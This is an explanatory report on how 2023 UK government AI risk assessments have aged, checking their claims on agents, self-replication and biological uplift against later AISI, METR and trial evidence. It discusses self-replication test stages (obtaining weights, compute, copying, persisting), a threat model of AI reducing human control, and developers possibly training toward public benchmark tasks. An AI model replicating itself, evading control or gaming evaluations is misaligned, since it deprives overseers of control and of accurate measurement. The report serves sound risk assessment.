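# How quickly government AI risk assessments go out of date, and how they can be kept current

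## What government AI risk assessments say, and what it means for one to be out of date

A government AI risk assessment is a document that one or more governments write, commission or publish to judge what AI systems can do and what harm could follow. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023, said that AI agents "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct". In December 2026 the UK's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack test in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

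The test network had no human defenders, and AISI ran the model without the safeguards that usually stop it from helping attackers, so the result doesn't show that a defended company would be breached as quickly. But the model did get through a network that took AISI five months to build, which it could not have done without correcting its own mistakes.

Both statements may be correct, since officials in 2023 were considering the models of 2023. The UK defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. A present-tense claim about frontier AI therefore applies to different models after every major release, even though its wording stays the same.

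### The documents and their standing

The UK government wrote its 2023 papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and listed three of them in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One is a discussion paper that covers current capabilities, likely improvements and a range of risks. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which includes five scenarios for 2030, after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September that year. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is based partly on intelligence assessments.

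The discussion paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it. GO-Science also put "Not a statement of government policy" at the head of Annex A. The UK government's landing page for *Frontier AI* (2023) shows an update on 28 April 2025, which readers could mistake for the date of the judgments. The only change logged for that day is the addition of *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*. In that report, GO-Science warns that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios swiftly for the 2023 summit and may have missed evidence.

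The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has more authority on its own subject. It published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and a successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It describes its assessment arm as "the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to the UK", with the job of informing policy, so these reports are official judgments but not policy.

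Two further documents are general surveys. In the *International AI safety report* (2025), 100 experts summarised the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the second edition in 2026 with the support of more than 30 nations, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Short Key Updates appear between editions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems.

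| Document | Publisher and date | Period covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | UK government, October 2023 | Models of late 2023, with an open-ended outlook | Published research, with comments from outside experts |
| Annex A | GO-Science, October 2023 | Scenarios to 2030 | Expert consultation and desk research |
| Annex B | UK government, October 2023 | To 2025 | Intelligence assessments, research, expert views, open sources |
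| First cyber assessment | NCSC, January 2024 | Two years | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic and open sources |
| Second cyber assessment | NCSC, May 2025 | To 2027 | The same mix |
| *International AI safety report* | 2025; second edition from AISI, 2026 | State of research at each edition | Scientific literature |
| Trends report | AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Models released from 2022 to October 2025 | AISI's own tests, with some outside data |

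The newest official judgment is much shorter: a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November.

### Agents, uplift, time horizons and the yardstick

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human help at each step. If you ask an ordinary chatbot which of three suppliers is cheapest, it replies with text, whereas an agent opens a browser, reads the three price lists, retries any page that fails to load, and fills in a spreadsheet. In 2023, developers built agents by wrapping a model in a scaffold, a program that prompts the model for a plan and then has it carry out the plan step by step. The best-known example was AutoGPT.

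Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the success rate. For example, if a hypothetical 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25, and the AI group's odds would be about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%. Someone who can write a feasible protocol may still be unable to complete the experiment.

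The NCSC also uses the word "uplift", but without numbers. Its scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". For the two years from January 2024, it expected AI to give novice criminals significant uplift in phishing, from a low base, and none in lateral movement, the stage at which an intruder spreads from one machine to others.

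A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Using a method from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), AISI found that the horizon on its cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. With a doubling time of *d* months, a horizon *h* grows to *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. One hour becomes about 2.8 hours in a year if *d* is eight, and about 5.3 hours if *d* is five. The five hours that GPT-6.2 Astra needed are the model's own working time, whereas a time horizon is measured in human working time.

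The probability yardstick gives each term a percentage range so that readers do not each supply their own. The UK government prints the full scale in Annex B: a "remote chance" is 0–5%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" or "probable" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. When officials judged in the same annex that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", they meant there was a 25–35% chance that it would. If a forecaster judges ten independent events "unlikely" and about three of them happen, the forecaster has done well.

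### Four kinds of statement

The same page of an assessment can hold statements that need quite different checks.

Some claims describe what AI systems could do when the assessment was written. The sentence about agents in loops is one example. Another, also in the UK government's discussion paper, is that no current AI system could persist, replicate and adapt by itself in cyberspace. Anyone with access to a newer model can test such claims again.

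Others are forecasts with an end date, like the one about hacking by 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". A forecast can go out of date before its end date if it rests on an assumption that proves false. In its January 2024 forecast, the NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI with a transformative impact on society, and asked readers to keep that assumption under review. GO-Science's five scenarios don't belong in this group, because it says they are not predictions.

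A statement about the state of the evidence describes the research, not the models. In the biology passage of the discussion paper, officials wrote that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything beyond tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for that. This is a much weaker claim than "AI adds nothing". AISI made a similar statement about current safety techniques in its letter of November 2026, telling Burnham that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

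Finally, assessments set out the steps of a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, how, and where AI would help. The UK government reasoned that an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it had both the disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The result would be catastrophic, it reasoned, only if the system also gained or was given control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, Annex B lists barriers that remain after someone has the instructions: components, manufacturing equipment, and tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Such steps tend to last longer than capability claims because they describe how an attack works rather than how capable current models are. They can still weaken, and officials noted in 2023 that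 the weapons barriers were already falling.

### Why a developer would start from one

To judge a new model's risk, a developer needs a threat model before it can decide what to test, and a government risk assessment already contains one. That threat model rests partly on evidence companies can't get, such as classified intelligence on what attackers want and can do. The government also has no model to sell, whereas GO-Science judges that commercial incentives are highly likely to influence what industry figures say about AI. If rival developers and a regulator all start from the same assessment, they can limit their argument to which step the new model makes easier, for whom, and by how much. An assessment used this way is a reference baseline. The UK government invites this use in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which calls AISI's report a "shared evidence base" for government,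 industry and researchers. The companies whose models AISI tests probably need the public version least, because until December 2025 AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

An old baseline can mislead a developer in opposite directions. If the developer copies the assessment's statements about capabilities unchanged, it will underrate its own model and may skip tests it ought to run. If it runs the tests but compares the scores with those of 2023 models, it will overrate what the release adds, since other models with similar skills are already on sale.

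### How a statement goes out of date

An assessment is most plainly out of date when what it says has become false. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they completed over 40% of hour-long tasks, so "struggle to perform most tasks" no longer fits. A big change in a score doesn't always make a statement false, though. Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the tests are simplified, so they don't show whether a model could persist and spread on the open internet. The 2023 sentence on replication is now much more doubtful, but it isn't clearly false.

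A forecast also goes out of date when the period it covers ends. The first NCSC assessment covered the two years to January 2026, and after that it no longer covered the present, however accurate it had been. The end date can also be unclear. In Annex B, officials wrote "to 2025", "by 2025" and "over the next 18 months". The 18 months ended in April 2025, but "by 2025" could mean by the start or the end of 2025.

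A statement can also go out of date when better evidence replaces its basis. AISI's report of December 2025 put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, AISI's figure was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. AISI had called eight months an upper bound, so the new figure does not refute the old one, but anyone who still plans with eight months is using a figure that AISI has since replaced. The biology sentence went out of date in the same way, because a study with an internet-only comparison group now exists.

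An outdated statement is hardest to notice when it is still true but no longer describes what matters, because a fact-checker will pass it. In 2023 the UK government judged open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. The forecast seems to have held, but by late 2025 the gap had shrunk to between four and eight months, according to outside data cited by the AI Security Institute. Someone worried about misuse now needs to know how many months pass before a capability behind a company's safeguards appears in a model without them, which can't be estimated from the 2023 forecast.

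An assessment can also be wrong on the day it is published, because the assessors misread the evidence or tested the models badly. Officials acknowledged in the discussion paper that researchers and users frequently find capabilities that testing before release had missed. To tell an original error from ageing, one has to look at how the models of the time performed, ideally with better tests than the assessors had. AISI's figure of under 5% for agents in late 2023 agrees with what officials wrote that October. AISI concedes that it may generally underestimate what models can do, so the agreement is not proof, but on this evidence the officials' statement was fair when they wrote it. An original error gives readers a reason to doubt the assessors' other judgments from the same date, while a statement that was right in 2023 and has since gone out of date only needs replacing.

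## The 2023 judgment on AI agents compared with later models

In its discussion paper, the UK government noted that AI agents in October 2023 could look up specific facts on the web, solve problems in the survival game Minecraft, and help chemists by finding information and writing code for laboratory robots. But it judged that agents "struggle to perform most tasks", and said they got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps.

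Officials also called models less reliable on tasks that need long-term planning or many steps, such as writing a novel. They blamed this partly on the limited amount of text a model could take in at once and partly on a shortage of training data from long tasks. They said that no current system could replicate by itself, but that agents could already do some of the tasks involved.

In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that "truly autonomous agents" would still need better infrastructure and platforms, better connections to internet tools, greater accuracy, better planning, a functional memory, and self-correction. It expected these advances to take substantial research. The annex is inconsistent about how weak the agents of 2023 were. In the summary, GO-Science wrote that agents needed these advances to do more than basic tasks "without human oversight", but in the detailed section it wrote "with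 human oversight". It probably meant the summary's wording, which fits "truly autonomous" better.

### The evidence behind the 2023 claims

Officials had little evidence about AutoGPT. GO-Science repeated a claim that AutoGPT had built an app by asking and answering its own questions, but warned that the claim came from an unverified blog. Its source for AutoGPT's loops was another web post.

In the discussion paper, officials cited one small pilot study for their statements on web browsing, long tasks and replication. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals, now called METR, reported the pilot in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four simple agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude.

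At each step the model could write its reasoning before choosing an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carried out the action and added the result to the next prompt. The 12 tasks ranged from searching a computer's files for a password to obtaining a consenting student's login by phishing. The researchers recorded 48 runs, one for each agent on each task, and a person judged whether the agent had finished. The researchers ended a run early if the agent was clearly not going to finish, for instance because it kept repeating itself.

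The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but "consistently failed to overcome difficulties" in complex tasks. In the phishing test, one agent took more than a hundred actions. Early on, its search instructions left out the target's university, so it researched a stranger with the same name and then based its email on the stranger's work.

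Kinniment and colleagues were interested in "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The 2023 claims about loops and about replication are closely connected, because an agent that can't correct its own mistakes won't keep running for long on the open internet.

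The researchers thought their tasks were considerably easier than replicating in the real world, so failure was strong evidence that these four agents could not replicate. Success would have been much weaker evidence that they could. The researchers also warned that other people might build better agents from the same models, and that the tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

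Other evidence from the time supports the 2023 judgment. The best GPT-4 agent completed only 10.59% of the tasks in *WebArena*, a test with working websites, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023).

### From minutes to hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best result any model had achieved on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% by late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The tasks were well-scoped engineering problems. Experts estimated how long each one would take a skilled person, and AISI normally ran each model ten times per task.

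METR's series has finer steps. For most tasks, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and timed them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer:

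*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The table shows estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
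| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The intervals are wide, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are well separated, so the jump between the two models is not noise. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, so the table alone doesn't show which model is better.

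These values predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme estimates. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the series on 20 February, with a first estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes. A 20% cut would reduce that to 11 hours 36 minutes.

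On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In early September that was still the newest entry in its list of updates, and METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The measurements are unreliable because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. If a model solves nearly every task, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to one half. Assessments of the strongest models of late 2026 therefore have to rely more on individual tests, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's run through AISI's simulated network.

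Long tasks also give indirect evidence about self-correction. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that can't respond to its own failed attempts would rarely finish such a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributed the growth in horizons largely to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

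### What the horizons leave out

Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments, so the 80% horizon is often more useful than the 50% horizon. It is also far shorter. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes, about one fourteenth of its 50% horizon. In the formula above, the 80% horizon equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *b* is 1 and a sixteenth if *b* is 0.5. A large gap between the two horizons therefore means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model completes some very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones.

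GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds, so even on the stricter measure the increase by February 2026 was about a hundredfold.

An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so its 50% horizon doesn't show whether it will be dependable or useless for a particular job. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

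Errors in the human times distort both numbers. METR estimates that correcting for them could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, which would narrow the gap without closing it. These uncertainties are too small to make the 2023 description fit later models. Reducing Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by 20% for the March correction and then by another 60% still leaves about 102 minutes, some 29 times GPT-4's horizon.

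Individual results can be odd when there are so few long tasks. On an older set of tasks, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval reaching beyond 20 hours, and said it didn't believe the upper end. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model had solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Since the topics of those tasks are public, a developer could train towards them, perhaps without intending to. Another participant in that discussion replied that the growth in horizons also appears over six years of models and in other sets of tasks. AISI's results support the reply, at least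 for the broad change since 2023.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, which is the strongest reason not to dismiss the 2023 judgment altogether. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. METR timed people who had little background on the tasks, like newly hired contractors, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what someone who knows the project does in eight hours. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

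Results also depend on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them were less robust. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon on such tasks would be between three and eight minutes, close to GPT-4's horizon on software in 2023. In the same note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

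### Self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication from the AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks the process into separate skills. For example, an agent might have to pass a bank's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI followed 11 of the 20 tests over time. They cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers a copy would need to run), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. AISI found that success on these 11 tests rose from 5% to 60%, with two models above 60% by summer 2025.

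Failure on these simplified tests is more informative than success, as with Kinniment and colleagues' tasks. In the real world, a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete them all about 13% of the time. The stages also differ in difficulty. In the third quarter of 2025, the top models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

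*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) makes a bolder claim in its title. The paper criticizes the 2023 study for dividing replication into separate tasks instead of testing it from end to end. This is a reasonable criticism, since a model might pass each part and still fail to combine them. But the paper also describes self-replication as one essential procedure within the wider threat model. The UK government's sentence also requires a system to persist and adapt, so successful copying alone doesn't refute it.

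The evidence that the sentence still holds is also getting old. AISI published its judgment in December 2025, based on models released up to that October, and METR's longest time horizons all come from models released after October.

### The claims one by one

The dates below are the earliest at which the evidence supports the verdict. A claim may have failed earlier, before anyone measured it.

| Claim in 2023 | Verdict | Earliest date | Reason |
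|---|---|---|---|
| Agents "struggle to perform most tasks" | Partly expired | Early 2025 | METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one hour on software; visual and messy work lag far behind |
| Agents "cannot self-correct" | Expired | March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues found a better ability to adapt to mistakes |
| Agents "often get stuck in loops" | Partly expired | Early 2025, by inference | Leading agents finish long software tasks, but these scores don't count loops directly |
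| AutoGPT is the best-known agent "as of late 2023" | Still standing | None | The date is part of the claim |
| Models are less reliable on long tasks | Still standing | None | Success still tends to fall with length, though over hours instead of minutes |
| No system can persist, replicate and adapt by itself | Still standing, with more doubt | Doubt from summer 2025 | AISI's simplified tests passed 60%, but it thought real success unlikely |
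| Agents need major advances to do more than basic tasks alone | Expired for software | Early 2025 | Agents complete hour-long tasks without help |

The claim about self-correction is the clearest failure, because "cannot" rules out any self-correction at all. Even in 2023 it was slightly too strong. In Kinniment and colleagues' study, one agent met a test designed to keep out bots, and the human overseer ended the browsing session. The agent then tried other approaches, though none worked. GPT-4o's five-minute horizon suggests that the claim was still roughly right in May 2024, so it probably went out of date between seven and seventeen months after publication.

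The 2023 paper's claim about long tasks has held up because it is a comparison. Officials didn't say how long a task had to be before models became unreliable, so no increase in the length of tasks models can handle could make the claim false. The claim is also little help to developers deciding how closely to supervise an agent, because they need to know whether reliability drops after four minutes or four hours.

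The evidence for the last row doesn't show how much each of GO-Science's six requirements contributed. Finishing a task shows only that planning, memory, accuracy and self-correction were together good enough for that task.

### The paper's own warning about tools and scaffolds

After describing agents, the UK government warned that frontier AI could be more capable than tests indicated. Officials expected further gains from better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning data, and from teams of AI systems. They wrote that a better scaffold could help an agent correct its mistakes or improve its long-term memory. These improvements don't require much computing power, so many people with access to a model could make them.

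Later tests by the AI Security Institute supported this. On SWE-bench, an open-source collection of software problems, it compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the same models in the best scaffolds from outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the minimal scaffold had not matched the best agents of the previous generation. Testing models only in a minimal scaffold could therefore make agents look a generation weaker than they were.

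By late 2025 the gap was closing, and AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or developers hadn't yet built good ones for the newest models. AISI also attributes some of the progress to reasoning models, which work through problems step by step and can keep track of what they have done. The 2023 discussion paper nearly anticipated this too, since it named training models to act as agents on the internet as a promising line of research.

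Officials considered that progress might be slow. In one of GO-Science's scenarios for 2030, "AI disappoints", systems still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. By 2025, much of that description no longer applied to agents doing software work. The discussion paper's warning was sound, but it gave no test score or date at which readers should stop relying on the sentence about loops. Anyone who copied that sentence without the passage after it would have left out the main reason to check it again.

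## The 2023 judgment on biological and chemical weapons compared with later evidence

In its discussion paper, the UK government made three claims about biology and chemistry that need to be checked separately. Officials wrote that existing models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". They wrote that it was unclear whether models added anything to tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this. They also judged that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", though they expected that near-future models could change this.

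The sentence about web search is easy to misread as a prediction, because it comes under the heading "Projected capabilities", right after a forecast that later models would make laboratory instructions more accessible.

In Annex B, the UK government also named materials, equipment and tacit knowledge as barriers. Officials thought dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (95–100%) continue to impede sophisticated physical attacks until 2025. They gave no probability for tacit knowledge.

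### Test scores against PhD-level experts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people who have PhDs or equivalent professional experience. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

AISI reports the models' scores relative to these baselines. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the biology experts' baseline of 38%, which means a score of roughly 23%. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% above that baseline, which means a score of about 61% (38% × 1.6).

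| Test | Expert baseline | First model above the experts | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts, or about 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts, or about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |

The baseline for chemistry troubleshooting was 38%. AISI described models' answers to chemistry questions as "quickly catching up", which suggests a smaller lead than in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is less evidence on chemical weapons in general.

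AISI also tests whether models can write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and one that scores below five lacks at least one essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Using AI graders could introduce errors, but AISI also checked selected protocols in a real laboratory.

Models are not better than experts at everything a laboratory scientist does on a computer. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, below the expert baseline of 54%. AISI found that models could retrieve the information for a genetic design task but struggled to complete the design from beginning to end. Still, "some ability" is much too weak a description of systems that beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting, one of the two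 skills that officials named in 2023.

### Studies that controlled for web search

The first studies with an internet-only comparison group appeared about three months after the 2023 judgment. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 points for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with AI and those of teams with only the internet in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024).

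These studies dealt with planning on paper and used models that are now several generations old. RAND's teams also had to use public versions, which sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions. The studies' null results were reasonable evidence about the chatbots of 2023 but provide very little evidence about later ones.

Later studies of written work found much larger effects. In AISI's protocol-writing experiment, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of success than those without it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is nearly right only if very few people succeed without AI.

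A second group found an effect of similar size. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, the novices with LLMs also beat experts who worked without AI.

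The overall multiple of 4.16 is probably not a plain average of the scores, because the biggest improvement on any single test was about fourfold. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work, and a few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the lower end of the interval is far enough above 1 that these weaknesses probably don't explain the whole effect.

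Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So the novices got about half of what the models could have given them, even when they only had to answer questions.

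### Novices in a real laboratory

Until 2026, published studies of hands-on work were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

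Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals mattered less than in RAND's study. Assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

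Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Expressed as an odds ratio, the measure AISI used, the result is about 0.78, compared with 4.7 for writing protocols.

With only nine successes in total, the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one AISI found for protocols. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a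 doubling.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The upper end of the interval may be the most useful number, since it makes an average benefit of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for these models and users.

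There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this step about six days sooner.

Most specialists had expected more. In a forecasting survey, experts and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. One of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

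### Why a good protocol may not lead to a working experiment

AISI's result on protocols and the null result in the laboratory can both be right. A language model can write a protocol, so a novice asked for one can finish the task by copying a good answer. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the procedure.

Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but someone who has never done the experiment may waste a week following a wrong answer that sounds confident. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the trial, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

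Researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and at RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that the models of 2026 were more accurate. Better models might have helped the participants if they failed partly because of wrong advice, but would not have helped much if they failed only because they lacked manual skill.

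They measured the quality of the advice, though, not whether anyone succeeded in using it. The trial's results apply only to models from mid-2025.

Some practical skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so they missed out on image-based help, which models had just become better at giving than AISI's experts.

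It is less clear whether people would have done better if they had used the models more. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much participants used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells. But in AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during a hard experiment were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because people may ask a model more when their experiments are going well or when they are stuck.

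The number of steps matters too. *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (Olvera) gives the example of a chain of seven steps with a 50% chance of success at each, which leaves less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance of success to 90% at three of those steps, the chance of completing the chain would rise to about 4.6%, which is nearly six times as high but still small. However, the calculation assumes a single attempt at each step. An attacker with time and money can try again, as the participants in the trial could, and this improves the overall odds considerably.

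### Materials, equipment and tacit knowledge

The trial did not test two of the barriers in Annex B, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a novice could set up such a laboratory alone. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts still listed equipment and regulated materials among the main obstacles. The forecast about supply chains ran to the end of 2025, and these studies give no reason to think it was wrong.

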